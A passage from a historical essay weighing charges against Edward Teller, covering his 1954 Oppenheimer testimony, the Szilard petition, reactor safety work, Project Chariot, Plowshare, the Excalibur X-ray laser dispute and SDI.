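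The next day, 28 April, Robb asked whether Teller meant to suggest that Oppenheimer was disloyal. Teller said he did not, and that he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal. Robb then asked whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. Teller replied that Oppenheimer's actions had often seemed to him "confused and complicated", and that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". He added, with some hedging, that he would feel "personally more secure" if public matters rested with others. McMillan thinks Robb led Teller towards the word "secure", and notes that Robb changed the subject as soon as Teller had said it.

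Most of the rest of Teller's testimony concerned the hydrogen bomb. He praised Oppenheimer as "a most wonderful and excellent director" of wartime Los Alamos and said that Oppenheimer had warmly supported the new design in 1951. But he also said that with Oppenheimer's moral support after the war, the country could have had the bomb about four years earlier. He admitted that no experiment could test this. The estimate is doubtful, since the only design anyone had in those years was the classical Super. When Robb asked what would happen if Oppenheimer went fishing for the rest of his life, Teller answered that the AEC's committees could all go fishing without affecting the people who did the work. He added that Oppenheimer's recommendations since the war had more often been a hindrance than a help.

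Gray finally asked whether giving Oppenheimer clearance would endanger the country. Teller saw no reason to deny it because of Oppenheimer's intentions, but he thought it "wiser not to grant clearance" on the basis of "wisdom and judgment, as demonstrated by actions since 1945". One of Oppenheimer's lawyers, Samuel Silverman, then asked whether there was any danger in letting Oppenheimer see secret data, leaving aside the quality of his advice. Teller called the question very hypothetical and said he believed there was none.

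That answer undercuts Teller's recommendation against clearing Oppenheimer. A clearance governs access to secrets, and Teller had described Oppenheimer as loyal and able to keep them. The AEC was free to ignore advice it disliked. Isidor Rabi had already told the board that the government need not consult Oppenheimer if it did not want to. Even Kenneth Pitzer, a Berkeley chemist who testified for the AEC and thought Oppenheimer had been wrong about the bomb, said that bad advice should have "no relevance to security clearance procedure".

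As he left, Teller held out his hand to Oppenheimer and said he was sorry. Oppenheimer shook it and replied that after what Teller had just said, he didn't know what Teller meant.

### How much the testimony mattered

The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer on 27 May. Gray and Thomas Morgan, a businessman, accepted that Oppenheimer was loyal but found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented and called the decision "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". Gray thought Evans's draft so weak that he had Robb rewrite it. On 29 June the AEC's commissioners upheld the decision four to one.

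Polenberg suggests that if the hearing had a turning point, it was Teller's appearance. The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees. In *Edward Teller on “Loyalty” (1948)* (2012), he finds no evidence that Teller changed the direction in which the board or the commissioners were already heading. Teller was one of forty witnesses, and his testimony fills 18 of the transcript's 992 pages. Oppenheimer's own testimony fills about 230, and Wellerstein thinks it hurt Oppenheimer far more than Teller's did. Brown and May, who had both directed Livermore and had often opposed Teller, also doubt that he affected the outcome in *Edward Teller in the Public Arena* (2004).

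Counting pages probably understates Teller's influence, though. Luis Alvarez told the board that Oppenheimer had discouraged physicists from joining the hydrogen bomb programme, then said Teller was his only source for this. Wendell Latimer said his impressions also came very largely from Teller. According to McMillan, Boris Pash, a wartime security officer, was the only witness for the AEC who used nothing Teller had supplied.

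The official reasons don't settle why Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Strauss's opinion for the commission rested on "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character, and the Chevalier story gave plenty of evidence for that. But Herken writes in his *Notes for Chapter Eighteen* that Strauss kept the hydrogen bomb out of the statement to avoid alienating other scientists. Eugene Zuckert, one of the four commissioners in the majority, signed a contract as Strauss's personal adviser after his term ended. Oppenheimer would probably have lost without Teller. Still, Teller helped the AEC's case, both on the stand and through what he had told others, so the charge that he helped remove a colleague who urged restraint is fair to that extent.

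On 16 December 2022 the US government vacated the 1954 decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, condemned "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". As energy secretary, she headed the department that had inherited the AEC's weapons work. Her criticism of the AEC's procedure leaves open whether Teller was right about Oppenheimer's judgment.

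### Ostracism

Teller did not expect the reaction to his testimony. On 13 May he wrote to Strauss that Oppenheimer's interference had been exceedingly harmful and that he hoped he could now speak of it "in the past tense". The AEC released the transcript in mid-June. When Teller visited Los Alamos that summer, the physicist Robert Christy, an old friend, refused to shake his hand. Teller wrote to Maria Mayer that he had felt "like Daniel in the Lyons Den" and that Rabi was the worst of the lions. The following spring a friend of Oppenheimer's described Teller and his wife as "quite miserable".

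By 2 July, Teller was telling Strauss that he had made "a grave mistake" in implying that a man's opinions could make him a security risk. He wanted to publish an explanation, but Strauss and Robb talked him out of it. Robb argued that Teller's friends didn't need a statement and his enemies would twist it.

Three of Teller's closest friends, Enrico Fermi, John von Neumann and Ernest Lawrence, died within a few years of the hearing, which left him more isolated. Dyson points out that Teller wrote nearly all his early papers with collaborators and most of his later ones alone. Dyson dates the change to 1952, when Teller moved to Livermore, so the hearing deepened an isolation that had already begun. Andrei Sakharov, himself a dissident, called the American physicists' behaviour towards Teller "unfair and even ignoble".

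### The Szilard petition

Teller's critics also cite a letter he wrote nine years before the hearing. In the summer of 1945 Leo Szilard sent him a petition to circulate at Los Alamos, asking the president not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". In his covering letter, Szilard argued that Americans blamed individual Germans for failing to protest, although protest would have put their lives at risk, and that scientists on the bomb project ran no such risk. He added that because the public knew nothing about the bomb, the few people who did had a greater duty to speak.

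Teller began his reply by admitting that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". He did not believe a particular weapon could be outlawed, because the more decisive it was, the more surely someone would use it in a real war. He thought the only hope was to end war itself by showing people that the next one would be fatal, and for this purpose "actual combat use might even be the best thing". He argued that scientists had built the bomb by an accident of history, which gave them no special right to decide its use. The responsibility for that decision belonged to the people as a whole, once they had the facts. He would quit if Szilard convinced him that the work was wrong, but he hardly thought he should start protesting.

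Szilard concluded from the secrecy around the bomb that scientists had to speak because the public couldn't, while Teller drew the opposite conclusion, that somebody had to tell the public. The weakness in Teller's position is that the public could not learn about the bomb until the government had used it or given up the secret. In July 1945, his principle therefore left the decision to a handful of officials.

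Teller later said that he had been inclined to sign. He took the petition to Oppenheimer, who told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and he felt relieved. He learned only years later that Oppenheimer had advised the government to use the bomb shortly before they spoke. A note that Teller sent Oppenheimer with a copy of his reply gives this account some support, since it says he believed the reply agreed with Oppenheimer's views "at least in the main points". But the account of the conversation itself rests on Teller's memory 38 years later, when he had good reason to share the blame, and his letter suggests that he had arguments of his own.

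### Speaking out after the war

Teller came to regret the letter. By 1983 he held that scientists' political opinions deserve no extra weight, but that scientists are obliged to speak when a political decision involves technical matters. "I failed my first test in Los Alamos," he wrote.

Soon after the Soviet atomic test in 1949, Teller briefed an Air Force general, Roscoe Wilson, and sent him to alert the service's leaders to the hydrogen bomb. The Air Force chief of staff heard on 13 October that such a weapon might be possible, and he recommended it to Congress the next day. Teller's lobbying was effective, but it was far from the public decision he had asked for in 1945, because most Americans did not know there was anything to decide.

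Teller and Oppenheimer were closer on secrecy than the hearing suggests. Teller testified that in the autumn of 1949 Oppenheimer had wanted any work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead more openly, and that Bethe had objected violently. Teller proposed that the government release almost all classified material after one year, with exceptions for things like submarine routes and blueprints, and that it require a detailed presidential order to keep anything scientific secret for longer. His argument was practical as well as democratic. He thought closed societies would always be better at secrecy, and Brown and May report his claim that the Soviet weapons programme had pulled ahead because the Americans hid their own work. He was still arguing for openness in old age. In the 1980s he and Dyson went to the Pentagon to ask the general in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to end its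 secrecy. The general agreed but did nothing. Teller was furious in private but went on supporting the programme in public.

Teller's support for international control lasted only a few years. In 1946 he welcomed in print the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer had largely drafted and which proposed putting atomic energy under an international agency. The Soviet Union insisted that the United States destroy its weapons before the two sides discussed compliance, and the plan failed. From the 1960s Teller treated arms control of any kind as a trap, because he expected the Soviets to cheat and the Americans to comply. Szilard spent the same years campaigning for disarmament. They debated it on national television in 1960 and stayed friends.

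The third charge against Teller, that he denied scientists a say in how their work is used, therefore fits his 1945 letter but not most of what he said later. His testimony at the hearing is harder to excuse on his own principles. If scientists must speak up on technical questions, they need to be able to give unwelcome advice without losing their clearances. Teller told the board that it would be wiser to deny Oppenheimer clearance, largely because of advice Oppenheimer had given. In his letter of 2 July 1954, Teller came close to conceding this.

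### Conviction, fear or resentment

Teller explained his testimony by saying that Oppenheimer had lied. In a 1996 interview, *Testifying and the repercussions*, he said his only regret was not telling the board that Robb had shown him the Chevalier passage. He said the hydrogen bomb "was not in my mind" and that he had not mentioned it. He also gave the passage as his reason in his 2001 memoirs.

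The transcript contradicts part of this, since he talked about the hydrogen bomb for most of his testimony. The bomb was also the grievance he had raised with the Bethes the night before. He had told Robb in March, well before he read the passage, that Oppenheimer should have no more influence. In July 1954 he regretted having penalised a man for his opinions and did not mention a lie. The passage may still have moved him from hoping that Oppenheimer would keep his clearance to opposing it. But of the three records Herken cites for that evening, only a diary dates from the time. Teller wrote another in 1963, and Robb wrote the third in 1967.

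Dyson defends the testimony as fair: any unknown person who had lied to a security officer about possible spying would have lost his clearance, and the rules should be the same for "peasants and princes". This is a reasonable defence of the verdict but a poor one of Teller's testimony, because Teller never brought up the lie. Dyson also writes that Teller answered "yes" when Robb asked whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, but Teller gave no such plain answer.

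István Hargittai, in *Judging Edward Teller* (2010), stresses that Teller had already lost Hungary and then Germany, and treats his expulsion from the community of physicists as a third exile. Peter Goodchild's *Edward Teller: The Real Dr. Strangelove* (2004) traces his conduct to harsh early experience, flaws of character and professional frustration. Parts of the testimony could support Goodchild's reading. Teller recalled that Oppenheimer had wanted him to leave Los Alamos in 1945, had told him to "keep your shirt on" after the Soviet test, and had declined to help with the hydrogen bomb. He may have resented all of it, but he also offered these episodes as evidence about policy, and the transcript can't show whether resentment or policy mattered more to him.

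His fear of Soviet power is much better documented. In an August 1948 letter to Norris Bradbury, which Wellerstein published, Teller wrote that the country must build up its military strength to the utmost or risk succumbing to communism. He also worried in the letter about loyalty investigations. He wanted to be free to read Russian propaganda, and he did not want to have to avoid people merely because they were communists. So it is believable that Oppenheimer's old associations did not trouble him much six years later. In March, April and May of 1954 he objected instead to Oppenheimer's influence over weapons, and the simplest explanation of his testimony is that he wanted to end that influence.

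## Reactor safety, Plowshare and missile defence

From 1947 to 1953, while campaigning for the hydrogen bomb, Teller chaired the committee that advised American reactor builders on what could go wrong with their designs. This work is the best evidence against the charge that he discounted danger, but it is hard to reconcile with some of his proposals soon afterwards.

### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

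The AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee in June 1947 to review the reactors that its laboratories and contractors wanted to build. *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, a short history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes Teller saying that the committee was about as popular, and as necessary, "as a traffic cop". Friends impatient for progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

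Most industries had learned safety from their accidents. Teller thought this was too dangerous for the nuclear industry, because a badly made car might kill ten people and a badly made airliner 150, but a reactor that released its contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. So the committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and guarantee that it could not happen. The members then tried to think of a worse but still plausible accident, and if they succeeded, they judged the designer's analysis inadequate. One member, an engineer, objected that safeguards should rest on experience, which nobody yet had, and he resigned after the first meeting.

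By 1951 the AEC required a written report on the hazards of each planned reactor. The designer had to list every known dangerous feature, show the calculations behind the safety claims, and describe the site's earthquakes, drainage, weather and population. In 1950 the committee also proposed a rule of thumb that a reactor's distance from the public in miles should be a hundredth of the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat would need to be five miles away. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the committee advised the AEC to build experimental reactors at a remote site, away from its existing laboratories. But the AEC always left it to its own commissioners, rather than the committee, to decide how much safety to trade for progress.

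McCullough, Mills and Teller set out the reasoning behind all this in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy. The danger lay in a reactor's contents, since a day after shutdown a large reactor would still hold as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. A runaway reactor would not explode like an atomic bomb. The paper compared running a reactor to making explosives and a virulent poison under the same roof, and called for operators to be as careful after ten safe years as on the first day. It also distinguished between a reactor's staff, who knowingly accepted some risk, and its neighbours, who had not, and called protecting the neighbours "a mandatory moral obligation".

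The following summer Teller led a group at General Atomic, a new company in San Diego, that tried to design a reactor nobody could blow up. Dyson recalled in Web of Stories' *Building a safe reactor at General Atomics* that the project was Teller's idea, and that Teller's test of safety was whether you could let a crowd of schoolchildren loose in the control room. Scientific American's *The future of nuclear power* describes Teller producing most of each day's ideas, many of them crazy-sounding, and Dyson patiently working through them.

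Dyson found the method they used. A reactor of this kind needs hydrogen to slow its neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily. The designers put much of the hydrogen inside the fuel. If the reaction surges, the hydrogen heats up with the fuel, so neutrons that bounce off the hydrogen come away faster and split fewer atoms. The reaction then dies down in a fraction of a second without anyone touching a control. General Atomic sold dozens of these reactors, called TRIGA, mostly for research and training. They were small, though, and the power stations that utilities later built still depended on pumps, valves and operators.

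### Sundial

In July 1954, a few weeks after the AEC ruled against Oppenheimer, Teller told a secret meeting of the GAC about "the possibility of much bigger bangs" than the Bravo test of that March. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that Livermore was working on two designs. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and set off Sundial, which would yield 10,000 megatons, 200 times as much as the largest bomb ever exploded. A 1963 study suggested that a weapon of Sundial's size, exploded 28 miles up, could start fires across an area about the size of France.

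The committee's members were "shocked", and one said it would contaminate the Earth. Isidor Rabi suspected an "advertising stunt". Livermore still worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place.

Most of what Teller said at the meeting is still secret, so it is impossible to know what use he had in mind. Others were also thinking on this scale. The Air Force asked about 1,000-megaton weapons in 1958, and its staff concluded that using one might be feasible but not desirable. Still, Teller almost certainly understood what he was proposing. Wellerstein (2012), in *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, repeats a colleague's story about a list of imaginary bombs on Teller's wartime blackboard. The delivery method for the largest was "Backyard", because it would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it went off. There is no sign that Teller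 saw such destructive power as a reason not to design the weapon.

### Fallout and the test ban

In public, Teller played down the danger of fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear tests. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), he and the physicist Albert Latter compared the risk from worldwide fallout to the risk of being an ounce overweight. In 1957, he had told President Eisenhower that with more testing, Livermore could make bombs almost free of fallout.

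Sakharov, working on the same question in the Soviet Union, reached a very different answer. In 1958 he calculated that each megaton, even from a "clean" bomb, would cause about 6,600 early deaths over the next 8,000 years, because neutrons from the explosion make radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. The two men's figures conflict less than they seem to, because Teller was estimating the average harm to each person alive, while Sakharov was adding up the harm to present and future generations. A tiny risk to each person can still mean many deaths among billions. They did disagree about whether very small doses do any harm at all, which scientists could not settle at the time.

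Teller's claim about the average dose was fairly well supported, since most scientists then considered it a minor short-term risk, but some people received much more than the average. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests, which reached children mainly through milk, would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans. Like the reactor's neighbours in Teller's 1955 paper, the people who drank that milk had not agreed to the risk, and most had not heard of it. Teller argued that falling behind the Soviet Union would be far more dangerous to them than fallout. That is an argument for accepting the harm, and he could have made it without minimising the harm by comparing it to an ounce of fat.

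In August 1963 Teller urged the Senate to reject the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He argued that the treaty would stop Americans from learning how to defend against missiles. He had a point, because the missile defences of the time relied on high-altitude nuclear explosions, and underground tests could not show how those would affect radar. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The weapons laboratories moved their tests underground and continued designing new warheads for almost thirty years.

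The charge that Teller discounted danger is therefore much more accurate for weapons than for reactors. He thought through possible reactor accidents more thoroughly than almost anyone, even when this annoyed his friends. But he started from the belief that the country needed weapons tests, and he was quick to conclude that their side effects were negligible.

### Project Chariot

Project Plowshare's first big proposal was a harbour at Cape Thompson, on the north-west coast of Alaska. The 1958 plan, Project Chariot, called for four 100-kiloton explosions to cut a channel and two one-megaton explosions to dig a turning basin for ships. The blasts would move 70 million tons of earth. Teller, by then Livermore's director, toured Alaska to promote the plan and offered to dig a harbour in the shape of a polar bear if Alaskans wanted one.

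It was not clear that Alaskans wanted a harbour. Teller presented the harbour as a port for exporting coal, but the sea there is frozen for nine months of the year and the coal was on the far side of a mountain range, with no railway. After Alaskan businessmen pointed this out, the planners dropped most of the economic argument and described Chariot more frankly as an experiment in nuclear excavation. They also cut the total yield from 2.4 megatons to 480 kilotons and later to 280 kilotons. Newspaper editors, church groups and the president of the University of Alaska still supported the blast.

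Residents of Point Hope, an Iñupiat village near the site, opposed the project, as did some of the biologists the AEC had hired to study the area. The biologists found that fallout from earlier tests was already moving up the Arctic food chain with unusual efficiency. Lichen takes its nutrients from the air, caribou eat the lichen, and the villagers ate the caribou. AEC officials visited Point Hope several times but failed to persuade the residents. Two of the biologists, Leslie Viereck and William Pruitt, lost their university posts after criticising the project. The university gave them honorary degrees in 1993.

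Other studies showed that the explosions would thaw the frozen ground and make the harbour's slopes unstable, so Chariot would have taught engineers little about digging in warmer places. In 1962 the AEC put the project "in abeyance" and never revived it. That August, scientists brought radioactive material to the site to see how water would carry it, then buried it under a mound of earth. The villagers learned of this thirty years later, when a researcher found the records.

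Chariot reflects poorly on Teller's judgment, for reasons that had little to do with physics. The bombs would have made a hole, but he was wrong to think anyone needed one, and he recommended it to people who would have had to live and hunt beside it.

### Plowshare's record

Between 1961 and 1973 Plowshare exploded 35 nuclear devices in 27 tests. The first, Gnome, vented radioactive steam in front of reporters the AEC had invited to watch. The largest, Sedan, yielded 104 kilotons and moved 12 million tons of Nevada soil in July 1962. It proved that nuclear explosives could dig on a large scale, but it sent a radioactive cloud towards the Mississippi. The 1963 test ban treaty forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border, which made it very hard to plan a canal through Central America.

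The programme then turned to natural gas. Engineers tried to free gas from dense rock by shattering the rock with nuclear explosions, in New Mexico in 1967 and in Colorado in 1969 and 1973. The first two tests released gas, but it was too radioactive to sell. In the third, they fired three 30-kiloton devices in a single well to make one tall chimney of broken rock, but the cavities failed to connect. By 1974 the gas work had cost about $82 million. Even after 25 years of production, sales would have recovered 15 to 40 per cent of that.

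Plowshare ended in 1977, after public opposition and cheaper ways of fracturing rock had removed most of the reasons for it. Teller was not alone in pursuing the idea. The Soviet Union ran a similar programme with 124 tests, and one of its gas projects reportedly worked well. But American promoters had estimated the cost of the digging while assuming that cleaner bombs would solve the problem of radioactivity.

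### The X-ray laser

Livermore's proposed X-ray laser, Excalibur, would turn some of the energy of a nuclear explosion into narrow beams. Thin metal rods would surround a bomb. X-rays from the explosion would turn each rod into hot, electrically charged gas, and for an instant its atoms would give off X-rays in step with one another, mostly along the length of the rod. Each rod would fire one beam in the direction it pointed, just before the explosion destroyed it. Because the atmosphere absorbs X-rays, the weapon would have to work in space.

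An X-ray laser's usefulness against missiles depended on its brightness, the power a beam delivers within a given angle, because a weak or spreading beam would not damage a missile thousands of miles away. After an underground test in December 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser. He said that the measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the project was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much brighter version, Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force.

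Super-Excalibur existed mainly as theory, and nobody had tested it with a nuclear explosion. The results for the original design were also less reliable than they had seemed. A review by the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, described a research programme "with many unresolved issues" and noted that Livermore's scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of the test data (GAO, 1986). The scientists rearranged some of their instruments as a result.

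Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the programme, drafted letters to correct both sets of claims. In the draft to Keyworth, he wrote that the laser was not ready for engineering and that many physics questions remained. In the draft to Nitze, he wrote that with current funding even the original Excalibur would not reach its brightness goal that century. He called a weapon like the one on Teller's desk "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff send neither letter, and Woodruff sent neither. He resigned his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance accusing Batzel of reprisals. Congressman George Brown asked for an investigation.

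GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) found that Livermore's official presentations, including Woodruff's own, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, for example, Woodruff reported "excellent quantitative agreement" on two of the three measurements at issue. Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. Woodruff had also given his views in person to Keyworth, at a brief meeting, and to Nitze, for about two hours, but never to McFarlane.

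Batzel argued in defence that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist", and that the later letters contained plenty of qualifications. The letters did contain qualifications, and Teller told McFarlane that success would take "considerable luck". John Foster, who investigated for the Department of Energy, reported that the officials concerned did not feel misled. But Foster had helped found Livermore and had once directed it, and the officials could have been misled without realising it. Batzel's point about Keyworth also does not apply to Nitze and McFarlane, who were not physicists.

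The 1988 GAO review compared Teller's statements with Livermore's official ones but did not ask whether the official ones were true. Its findings therefore don't vindicate Teller, since the whole laboratory could have been too hopeful. GAO also did not check whether the official records contained anything like the claim about the desk. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim. The official estimates never gave a date for Super-Excalibur, whereas Teller had suggested a few years. Representative Pete Stark called the review inaccurate, misleading and biased and demanded a retraction, but the auditors stood by it in 1989, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

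In *Teller's War* (1992), the journalist William Broad blames Teller for deceiving the government about the laser, and so about missile defence. Teller's letters cannot have led Reagan to announce SDI, because he announced it in March 1983, nine months before the first letter. But Teller had lobbied the White House for missile defence before the announcement, and his letters afterwards encouraged officials to believe that a decisive weapon was near. The government gave up on the laser in the early 1990s without having built one. Of the five charges against Teller, the charge that he promised too much is the best supported, even if his laboratory shares the blame.

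### Polaris, SDI and the end of the Cold War

Teller's optimism had proved justified at least once. In 1956 the Navy was planning to put large, liquid-fuelled missiles on ships. Teller told a Navy study that Livermore could soon make a warhead light enough for a much smaller missile, while Los Alamos was more cautious. The Navy trusted Teller's estimate and designed the Polaris missile around a warhead that did not yet exist. Livermore produced the warhead, and the first submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Early versions of the warhead had a faulty safety mechanism that could have stopped many of them from exploding, but Dyson judges that Livermore's weapons eventually proved as rugged and reliable as those of Los Alamos.

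Submarines are hard to find, so neither side could hope to destroy the other's in a surprise attack, and many strategists think they made nuclear war less likely. If so, Teller's contribution to them was probably his most useful after 1952. It also gave officials some reason to listen when he again promised a weapon that nobody had built.

His admirers argue that SDI made the Soviet leadership fear an expensive race in a field where the Americans were ahead, and that this fear pushed Mikhail Gorbachev towards arms control and reform. On this view, the failure of the X-ray laser hardly matters, provided Soviet leaders believed that some form of missile defence might work.

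Both sides cite the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 as their main evidence. Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without a deal. Gorbachev clearly took the programme seriously. Critics reply that no part of it was within ten years of being ready, so Reagan gave up an extraordinary offer to avoid a restriction that would have made little difference. The deal would have been far from certain to survive, since neither man had prepared his generals or allies for it.

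Gorbachev's next move fits poorly with the theory that SDI forced him to negotiate. In February 1987 he stopped making limits on SDI a condition for an agreement on medium-range missiles, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing those missiles, their first big agreement. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, had urged him to drop the condition, arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat such a shield cheaply. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who has studied Soviet records of the period, finds that Moscow's military response consisted largely of projects already under way and did not start a ruinous new arms race. SDI may have strengthened Gorbachev's wish to negotiate, but he also had a stagnant economy and a war in Afghanistan to worry about.
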